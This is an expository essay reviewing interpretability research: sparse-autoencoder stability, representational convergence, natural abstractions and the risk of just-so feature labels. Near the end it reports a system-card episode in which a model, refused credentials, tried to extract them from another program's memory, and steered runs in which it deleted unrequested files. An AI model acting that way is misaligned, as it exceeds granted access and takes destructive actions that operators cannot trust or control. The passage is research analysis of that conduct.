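In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested whether SAE latents are complete and atomic by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

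*SAE stitching* tests completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checking whether the smaller one then copies activations better or worse. For the earlier activation (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), a small SAE with one active latent, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and value 2, produces the copy (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the squared error is 0.25. Adding a latent that writes 0.5 along the third axis removes the error, so this latent carries information that the small SAE lacked. Adding a near-duplicate of the existing latent instead changes the copy to (2.4, 3.2, 0) and raises the error to 4.25.

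Leask and colleagues call a latent *novel* if adding it to the smaller SAE helps, and a *reconstruction latent* if adding it hurts because the smaller SAE already represents the same information. To insert a reconstruction latent, they had to remove its counterparts from the smaller SAE. They couldn't test every combination, so they sorted latents by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In their GPT-2 experiments, a latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, meaning it was more than about 46° from all of them.

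The experiments mainly used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel compared with those in the smallest SAE. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When the phrase appeared, the smallest SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. The smallest SAE was missing this information rather than representing it more coarsely.

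Some reconstruction latents resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square". We would expect this from Smith's example of the coloured shapes, because a code with one latent per combination is sparser than one with separate latents for colour and shape.

To see whether such latents break down further, the team built *meta-SAEs*. A meta-SAE is an SAE whose training data are the directions in another SAE's dictionary. It tries to rebuild each direction from a few entries of a smaller dictionary of its own. Leask and colleagues took the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents and trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 entries, about four of which were active for each latent. Here are three of the results:

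| Latent in the original SAE | Entries that the meta-SAE used to rebuild it |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| The Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

GPT-4o-mini, given only the labels of the entries, picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time. The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often combinations of the latents in smaller ones.

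This is good evidence about the directions, but weaker evidence about how the network uses them. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of the rest may distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists. Two directions can also overlap without one being a component of the other. If a network should mostly treat Einstein as it treats other scientists, training will tend to make the Einstein and scientist directions more similar, even if later layers respond to Einstein as a unit. Whether "Einstein" is a compound in GPT-2 depends on what those layers do with it, which a meta-SAE doesn't measure.

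Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. That is sound advice for a pragmatist, but a realist would want to know which latents persist across sizes. Peng and colleagues' figure of 70% is one answer, although it comes from embeddings of whole texts.

### Different starting points

Researchers choose the dictionary size for a reason, but the *random seed* is an arbitrary number that sets an SAE's starting weights. A fact about the network shouldn't depend on it.

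Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, with different random seeds. Two SAEs may learn the same latents in a different order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights, which determine when a latent fires, and once with the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings matched it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and two with about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared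 42%.

Adding more runs turned up counterparts for more latents, but only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a model given its label could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated it. Yet its assigned partner in another run was almost unrelated to it. So a good label doesn't show that a second run would find the same latent.

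In a much larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't contradict the 30% figure.

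| | The 30% figure | The 75% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of one feedforward step | Residual stream |
| Latents in each SAE | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| SAEs compared | 2 | 96 |
| What has to match | Encoder weights and decoder direction | Decoder direction only |

Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents. The matching standard can matter even more than dictionary size. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied both standards to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. It found that 48% of latents had a counterpart in another run when only decoder directions had to match, but fewer than 2% did when the encoder weights had to match as well. Both seed studies found that it makes little difference whether each latent must have its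 own partner or several may share one.

The 75% average also covers wide variation between latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, 52% of latents were "stable", meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were "unstable", meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, and their labels more often mentioned surface details, such as fragments of words. GPT-5 could usually classify a latent as stable or unstable from its label alone.

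To find out how much the unstable latents matter, the team deleted randomly chosen latents from the SAE's copies of activations and ran GPT-2 on what was left. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are less active. Deleting unstable latents still harmed GPT-2's predictions much less. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know what drives most of a model's behaviour, but less so for someone looking for a rare behaviour, because the feature behind it might also fire rarely and have little effect on average.

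### Many dictionaries for one plane

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that it is a mistake to expect single directions to recur across runs, even when the runs see the same data. If a concept occupies a manifold, an SAE can cover, or *tile*, it in many equally good ways, so two runs can learn different directions.

Suppose the activations for some concept are spread evenly around a circle. One SAE covers the circle's plane with three latents, which point at 0°, 120° and 240°. Latents can't take negative values, but mixtures of these three can still reach every point in the plane. Another run might learn latents at 60°, 180° and 300° instead. Each of these is 60° from the nearest latent in the first run. The cosine of 60° is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so a seed study would count the two SAEs as having no latents in common.

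Yet both SAEs rebuild every point on the circle perfectly. The first SAE rebuilds the point at 90° as 0.58 of its 0° latent plus 1.15 of its 120° latent. The second rebuilds it as 1.15 of its 60° latent plus 0.58 of its 180° latent. The average sparsity penalty around the circle is also the same, so training doesn't favor either arrangement. The plane is real and both runs find it, but no fact determines which three directions in it are the right ones.

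Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that this can happen. They built activations from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents behaved a little like this. Individual latents didn't recur, but the subspace they spanned in one run closely matched the subspace they spanned in another. This match is less specific than it sounds, because the subspace had about 60% as many effective dimensions as the activation space. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of an average direction. Smaller sets of leading directions also carried over between runs. The team doesn't claim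 that every unstable latent in a real model comes from this kind of freedom.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents with many close neighbours recurred more often in SAEs for a small Pythia model. Crowding predicted stability better than any other statistic they tried. They had expected the opposite, and the result seems to count against the idea that latents are unstable because an SAE can rearrange them within a small region. If that were the reason, latents in crowded regions should be the least stable.

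A latent with many close neighbours might seem to recur only because one of them is always close enough to pass the threshold. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens, and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with almost none for the second-best matches. So the tiling explanation may be right for concepts such as the days of the week, but it doesn't seem to account for most of the instability in these SAEs. It would help to know how often the unstable latents lie on known manifolds. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable group is mostly word fragments and punctuation, which are not obvious candidates.

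### Agreement that the method creates

How an SAE is trained also affects how often its latents recur. SAEs that keep only the *k* largest entries have fewer stable latents than SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty (52% against 81% in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison). But the more stable SAEs reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately, accounting for 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

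Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. In SAEs for a small language model, this raised the share of latents that met the strict matching standard from under 2% to about 35%, counting only latents still in use. In the case they examined most closely, however, the penalty also cut the number in use from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents may therefore have no more than roughly doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), and most of the improvement came from discarding latents that didn't match. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would have learned similar latents.

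Features can even match by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had all started from the same seed. They think this probably explains an earlier finding that latents in neighbouring layers match well.

High agreement therefore does not prove that a method has found the network's own parts. Principal component analysis returns the same directions whenever it runs on the same data, barring ties, and for the texts about cats and dogs it always returned the difference between the two animals. Failure to recur is more informative. If a latent disappears when only the seed changes, a realist needs a reason, such as tiling, to keep treating it as a part of the network.

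### The same features in other networks

*Zoom In*'s claim that analogous features form in different networks is now called *universality*. Some of the evidence is older than the claim. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi found that the early layers of vision networks are more interchangeable than the later ones. In 2023 Dravid and colleagues described "Rosetta Neurons", units for similar visual concepts that appear in vision models with different designs, tasks and training data. The agreement in early layers is less surprising than the Rosetta Neurons, because detecting edges is useful in almost any system that handles photographs.

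*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) gives each language model a pair of adapters, which translate its activations into a shared space and back. A single SAE with 32,768 latents, trained in that space on activations from four models, left 13–15% of their variance unexplained. Without further training, the same SAE left only 11% unexplained on a fifth model, OLMo. The same numbered latent could therefore be used in all five models.

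Finding a latent in several models doesn't show that it means the same thing in each. For 590 candidate latents, the project compared the inputs that activated each latent most strongly in different models. Of all the inputs on either model's list, typically 57% were on both. Some of this agreement must also come from the adapters, since a good enough adapter can align quite different representations.

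### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a much bolder form of universality, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and sentences are the shadows, and networks learn to represent the reality that casts them.

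Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the 10 other images that a vision model placed nearest to it. They then found the 10 captions that a language model placed nearest to that image's caption, and counted how many of them belonged to the 10 images. The average share is the *mutual nearest-neighbour* score. It is 1 if the neighbours always match, and about 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, if the two models are unrelated. One typical pair of models scores 0.135, which is an average of between one and two shared neighbours out of 10. They found that better language models scored higher.

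Several teams have since checked how much of this comes from the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways large models can look alike by chance. Activations with thousands of dimensions and only 1,024 examples produce many accidental correlations, which inflate scores based on whole sets of distances or correlations. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a high score.

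To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, recomputed the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. They took a threshold *τ* that the shuffled scores rarely exceed and rescaled the real score *s* as

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. After this correction, the mutual nearest-neighbour score still correlated with the language model's ability, at about 0.85, but the correlation for a popular measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They named this the *Aristotelian* hypothesis, after Plato's pupil.

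*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important difference between the measures is whether they depend on numerical distances, not whether they are local or global. The measures that survived the correction consider only which items are neighbours, while those that failed also depend on distances. The paper introduces a measure that covers the whole dataset without comparing distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each model, then counts the links that two models share. This overlap also increased with the models' ability. When the lengths of the links had to match as well, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. On this evidence, models roughly agree on which items belong together, both locally and across the whole dataset, but not on how far apart they are.

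The scheme may be very rough indeed. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car. Two models can then agree for lack of alternatives. With millions of images to choose from, a vision model might pick out a car in the same pose, while a language model picks out a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues kept the same vision and language models and enlarged the set to be searched:

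| Items to search | Score with 10 neighbours | Score with 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Agreement stayed steady only when Koepke and colleagues counted a fixed share of the items as neighbours, such as the nearest 1%. It didn't drop as sharply between models that both work on images, or both on text. They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. They borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, which means the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick senses heat and a bat senses echoes, so their worlds overlap only in part.

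*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. An item's 10 nearest neighbours among 15 million are far closer to it than its 10 nearest among 1,024, so the larger dataset makes the test harder even though the models are the same. Koepke and colleagues would accept this, but they argue that two models with the same representation would pass the test at every scale. The disagreement is about what "converge" should mean, and *From Plato to Aristotle* sensibly proposes describing what two models share by listing which tests they pass.

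Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between ability and agreement levels off for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 when the team cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Agreement wasn't significantly linked to skill at mathematics problems, as we'd expect if it reflects knowledge of the visible world.

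The best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3 with good captions, compared with around 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Some pairs agreed more closely than the two halves of CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match images with text. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items at a time, so their results again support the trend but don't resolve the objection about fine detail.

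A language model that represents two captions of the same scene very differently will score badly, even if it captures what they have in common. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) finds that correcting for this changes both the ranking of models and the apparent effect of size.

These measurements all compare which inputs have similar activations, not which features the networks use. Suppose one network represents "cat" and "dog" by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has the same activations rotated by 45°. The distances between activations are the same in both, so the networks have identical neighbours and a score of 1. But the second network's neurons correspond to the sum and difference of "cat" and "dog". Even perfect convergence of this kind would not show which directions, if any, are the networks' parts. It would show that the two networks represent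 the same things as similar, which is closer to what Quine asked of natural kinds.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, bases his *natural abstraction hypothesis* on the structure of the world rather than on networks. It holds that most of the detail in any part of the world doesn't affect what happens far away, and that a few summary quantities capture nearly everything that does. For a gas in a box, these include its energy and volume. If so, any capable mind that has to predict the world, human or artificial, should end up using roughly the same summaries.

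Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that makes part of this precise. (The latents of their title are hidden variables in an agent's model of the world, not entries in an SAE's dictionary.) They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some data but may explain the data with different variables. A variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know the variable, the different parts of the data tell us nothing more about one another.
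- *Redundancy*: we can work out the variable from any one part.

Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 2,000 times, and we treat the first and second thousand tosses as the two parts. If we know the coin's bias, we learn nothing more about the second thousand tosses from the first, so the bias mediates between them. We can also estimate the bias from either thousand alone, usually to within about three percentage points, so the bias is also redundant.

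Now suppose another agent explains the tosses with a quite different variable, which also accounts for everything the two halves have in common. That includes the bias, because it can be estimated from either half. The other agent's variable must therefore determine the bias, at least approximately, even if the agent has no word for it. This is how the theorem guarantees that one agent can translate its concepts into another's. The guarantee still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately, as they do with the coin.

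The theorem doesn't establish how often natural variables exist, or whether networks represent them in a form researchers could find. The theorem's two conditions depend on how we divide the data into parts. If we treated each toss as a separate part, the bias would still mediate between the tosses, but nobody could work it out from a single toss. As evidence that concepts converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell cite the human-interpretable structure in current networks and Huh and colleagues' results. The later work on those results supports agreement about broad categories much better than agreement about everything a mind might have a concept for.

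### The world, the data or the method

A feature may turn up twice because it reflects a division in the world, or because the two searches had something in common. Two SAEs with different seeds share a network, a loss function and usually the same training text in the same order, which Lim and colleagues note probably makes their latents easier to match. Their agreement therefore shows little more than that the starting weights don't matter.

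If different language models have the same features, a shared network can't be the explanation. But most of these models are transformers trained to predict text, much of it from the same public websites. Vision models and language models differ in both their kind of data and their training task, so even rough agreement between them is hard to attribute to the method alone. That agreement is the best evidence so far that something outside the networks is responsible. Shared architecture could still explain part of it, because the vision models in these comparisons are mostly transformers too.

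The human interests that shape the training data are harder to remove. People choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and the comparisons rely on captions that describe what people notice in a picture. The models could therefore be converging on our way of sorting the world. Koepke and colleagues' result fits this reading, since the broad categories models agree on are the ones people usually name in captions.

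A stronger test would use measurements that nobody had sorted into human categories. Suppose one network learned from protein sequences and another from raw measurements of how proteins behave, and both came to rely on the same chemical structure that no chemist had described. Neither human language nor a shared dataset could easily explain the match. Researchers would still have to rule out their search method as the cause, by using a different method on each network.

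The reason models share features matters less to someone who only wants to reuse one model's feature labels on the next. Agreement due to shared training data is as useful for that as agreement due to the structure of the world, as long as the next model learns from similar data. But agreement due to shared data would be a poor basis for predicting how a model will represent things that people have never described.

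## Explanations fitted after the fact

A latent may appear in every SAE run and still have the wrong label, because people usually write the label after seeing when the latent fires. Critics call such after-the-fact explanations *just-so stories*, after Rudyard Kipling's 1902 children's stories. In one of them, the leopard gets his spots when a friend with black colouring on his fingertips presses them all over his coat, which explains why the spots come in little clusters. In 1978 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould applied Kipling's phrase to much of what biologists were writing about evolution.

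A year later he made the case at length with the geneticist Richard Lewontin in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979). The paper begins with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Below the dome, the arches leave four tapering triangular spaces, or spandrels. Anyone who puts a dome on such arches gets these spaces, whether they want them or not. But each spandrel holds a mosaic that fits it so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the space for the picture.

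Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of making the visitor's mistake. They argued that biologists divide an organism into traits and then look for the purpose natural selection designed each one to serve. Either step can go wrong. The human chin may not be a separate trait, since it results from the interaction of two growth fields in the jaw. *Tyrannosaurus* surely used its tiny front legs for something, but that use doesn't explain why they were tiny.

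Gould and Lewontin's main complaint was that such explanations never had to be tested. A biologist named Barash had placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males were aggressive towards the model and, to a lesser extent, towards their mates. By the third time, they were much calmer. Barash reasoned that a rival is a threat only before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin replied that the males might simply have recognised the same dummy. Barash could have checked by showing a male the model for the first time after the eggs were laid. The bird should attack if the earlier males had calmed down only because they recognised the dummy, and stay calm if Barash was right.

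Another team repeated the experiment with a related species, and its males were never aggressive towards their mates. The team suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in this species, which would make both results consistent with natural selection. Gould and Lewontin asked "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study".

Adaptationists had a good reply. The biologist Ernst Mayr pointed out in 1983 that scientists in every field try another hypothesis when the first fails, and that physiologists have learned a great deal by asking what organs are for. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, parodied the original title and called his article a critique of a "rhetorical programme". Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, later described his target as the idea that selection explains everything about the form of organisms, not natural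 selection itself.

Mayr's point also applies to interpretability. Researchers who learn that a latent doesn't stand for coffee can reasonably try another label. They go wrong only if they would keep believing that the latent stands for something no matter how many labels failed.

### What makes an explanation a just-so story

A just-so story is an explanation that was fitted to known facts and has passed no test it could have failed. Fitting an explanation to known facts isn't a fault in itself, since most explanations begin that way. If Barash had run the missing experiment and the birds had stayed calm, his explanation would still have been fitted after the fact, but it would no longer have been a just-so story.

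Whether an explanation "could have failed" is a matter of degree. By Bayes' rule, a passed test changes the odds on an explanation as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose we start out 10% confident in an explanation. The table compares three kinds of evidence for it.

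| Evidence | Chance of passing if true | Chance of passing if false | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts it was adjusted to fit | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| A lenient test | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| A demanding test | 95% | 10% | 51% |

Someone who keeps adjusting an explanation until it fits will end up with one that fits, whether or not it is true. The fit is therefore no evidence for the explanation, and passing a lenient test is very little evidence.

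Researchers doing exploratory work should still produce plausible stories. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare their tools to a microscope and argue that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. A plausible story becomes a just-so story when researchers or their readers treat it as a finding before anyone has tested it.

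### One neuron, three meanings

Labels that people write from top examples are especially prone to this. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google recorded the last-layer activations of BERT, an early language model, for 624,712 sentences from four datasets. They then listed the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were about the meaning of songs, which suggests a neuron for song titles. But the same neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940, and those from novels described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

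To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random samples.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

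A neuron's top examples do share a pattern, but the top examples along a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, share one just as often. A visible pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of the network. The patterns also changed with the data, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different ones across the four datasets.

Suppose, for example, that activations have two dimensions. Quora's questions about songs lie near (3, 1) and its questions about recipes near (1, 4), while Wikipedia's dated events lie near (3, −4) and its biographies near (0, 2). Along the first axis, the top examples have a value of about 3 in both datasets, but they are songs in Quora and dated events in Wikipedia. Along the second axis, they are recipes and biographies. If similar sentences lie close together, the ones farthest along any direction will usually resemble one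 another. Bolukbasi and colleagues found both conditions in BERT, where nearby sentences were alike and the four datasets occupied different regions.

Some patterns did carry over between datasets. The team tracked how often particular words appeared at different points along each neuron's direction. In the novels, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 27% of the pairs of a word and a neuron. Only 5.9% moved steadily the same way in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, but we would expect about 3% if the two datasets were unrelated. So a neuron's direction can have a meaning that holds across datasets, but we can't learn whether it does from the top examples in one dataset.

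### Coffee and coffins

Labels for SAE latents still come from examples, although SAEs were meant to give researchers units with clearer meanings than neurons. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* checked some of the labels that an OpenAI model wrote for public SAEs covering all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE has about 32,000 latents. One latent in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff", which occurs in "coffin" as well as in "coffee shop".

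The researchers then strongly suppressed this latent while the model continued a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model, which wrote about a coffin without the intervention, switched to words such as "casket". This wouldn't be expected if the latent stood for coffee, but it fits a latent for a string of letters, since suppressing that should remove the word "coffin" and leave the idea of a coffin alone. The latent may therefore be a real part of the model with a bad label. A latent for spelling is quite plausible so close to the output, where the model has to choose its next token.

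Other labels failed in different ways. A latent labelled "Morocco" also fires on "morsel" and "morals". One labelled as drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fires after the words "cup of", even when the cup holds poison, but doesn't fire on the word "coffee" alone. One labelled as climate change is active on almost 97% of all tokens.

The researchers also compared five latents in layer 18 whose labels all mention coffee, in connection with things such as cafés, wine or cultural significance. They wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label. The intended latent responded more than the other four to only two of the five lists, and random guessing would get one right on average. Readers can therefore infer very little about the differences between the latents from the differences between their labels.

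The researchers picked their examples by hand and don't present them as representative. They also found labels that held up, including one for regret and sadness and one for coffee, whose latent responds to coffee in English, German and Japanese. So the study shows that a public label can be badly wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Texts that a latent misses

The coffee latent fired on something outside its label. A latent can also fail to fire on texts that fit its label, and its top examples don't show this because it fires on all of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a test for such misses. For each latent, they collected 15 snippets of text that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

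The researchers deliberately kept the latent's label out of the request. If they had included it, a miss might only have meant that the label was too broad. In this test, a miss means that the latent did not activate on a text much like those that activate it.

The main experiment sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that has about a million latents. Most of the sampled latents did well. But of the 1,347 whose labels had scored at least 0.9 in automatic checks, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. Chance would explain only some of these failures. A latent that fires on 85% of suitable texts would miss at least five out of ten about 1% of the time, which would account for roughly 13 of the 82.

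GPT-4.1-mini might also have written poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed human judges texts that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with texts that had activated it and texts written for other latents. The judges weren't told which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated".

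These numbers cover only the easier latents, because Tian and colleagues left out those that fire rarely or stop firing when a passage is cut short, almost 80% of their sample. They also found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. Feature absorption would produce such a drop.

Missed cases matter most when someone uses a latent as an alarm. If a latent for harmful requests fires on only half of them, its failure to fire is weak evidence that a request is harmless, even if every passage that activates it is harmful.

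### A label is not a cause

A label can correctly describe when a latent fires and still mislead people about the latent's effects. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a different result from Astral Codex Ten's story about the model, which seemed to be an example of such a label. In the story, suppressing latents for security risks backfired.

In the episode, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials it needed and reported this. When the user replied that it had managed before, the model began searching for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" fired periodically throughout. Anthropic then reran the episode many times, pushing the model's activations along or against this latent's direction.

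Both pushes reduced the search for credentials. When Anthropic pushed against the direction, the model didn't consider searching the memory and went about the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic pushed along it, the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Two explanations sound reasonable, but each fails one of these tests. If the label named a cause, pushing along the direction should have made the behaviour worse. The blog's explanation, that the latent restrains the model, implies that pushing against the direction should have made it worse.

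In some other episodes, a moderate push along such directions increased the bad behaviour, and a stronger one led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that these latents represent both a forbidden action and a sense that it is bad. On this account, a weak push makes the action more salient, while a strong one triggers a refusal. As support, the card notes that the ten emotion directions closest to the "unsafe and risky code" latent are all negative and agitated, with "hateful" and "disgusted" among the top three.

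This support is modest, since the highest cosine similarity is 0.13 and the directions are therefore still more than 80° apart. The explanation is also flexible enough to fit bad behaviour that rises, falls, or rises and then falls, depending on which role dominates at each strength. A riskier test would remove the emotional component from the latent's direction and push along what is left. If Anthropic is right, refusals should become rarer and the unsafe action more common. Because the removal would alter the direction only slightly, a large change in behaviour would be hard to explain in any other way.

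The card reports another surprise that has better support. Pushing the model towards calm, positive emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. Anthropic then looked at transcripts in which nobody had intervened, and found that positive emotion directions were also more active just before destructive actions. This second check could have contradicted the first result. Anthropic's explanation, that negative emotions make the model stop and ruminate as people do, hasn't been tested in a comparable way.

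### Choosing which cases to show

Even a well-tested explanation can mislead readers who take it as typical. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. For each prompt they drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how the active latents influence one another and the answer. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

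The team tested this path by suppressing the latents for Texas and activating those for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". This was a demanding test because a model that had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin would have had no intermediate step representing Texas to replace. The team had also chosen its labels before measuring the effects of any intervention.

Some of its other checks were easier to pass. The method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects measured before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement is trivial and give most weight to changes in the model's output.

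"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It describes the published cases as successes and as "undoubtedly a biased sample". This bias doesn't weaken the paper's claim about the Dallas prompt, since one good example is enough to show that the model *can* reason in two steps, but it does matter for claims about how the model usually works.

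It also affects how much to trust an untested graph. Suppose the method finds the right explanation for 20 prompts out of 100, and 5 of the other 80 graphs are wrong but look convincing. A researcher who keeps the 25 convincing graphs will be wrong about a fifth of them. Follow-up interventions are important because nothing in the graphs themselves would distinguish these five from the other 20.

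Lindsey and colleagues' best-known case is a rhyming couplet. Before the model started the second line, latents for "rabbit", the word that would end it, were already active, and suppressing them changed the ending. But the team found latents for a planned word in only about half of the poems it examined. The team suggests that the transcoder may have missed some, or that the model may not always plan. If researchers can always attribute a missing latent to the transcoder, then poems without one can't count against the claim that the model plans. To find out how often it does, they would need a sign of planning that doesn't depend on the transcoder.

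### Studying how the network got there

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks that interpretability researchers neglect that history. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she criticises methods that look only at the finished network. Biologists also need history to explain what they see. Whatever *Tyrannosaurus* used its front legs for, biologists have to look at its ancestors to learn why they were small. People once believed that a small bird fed a cuckoo chick out of hospitality. Watching the bird wouldn't have corrected them, but the evolution of the cuckoo explains why the bird is tricked into feeding the chick.

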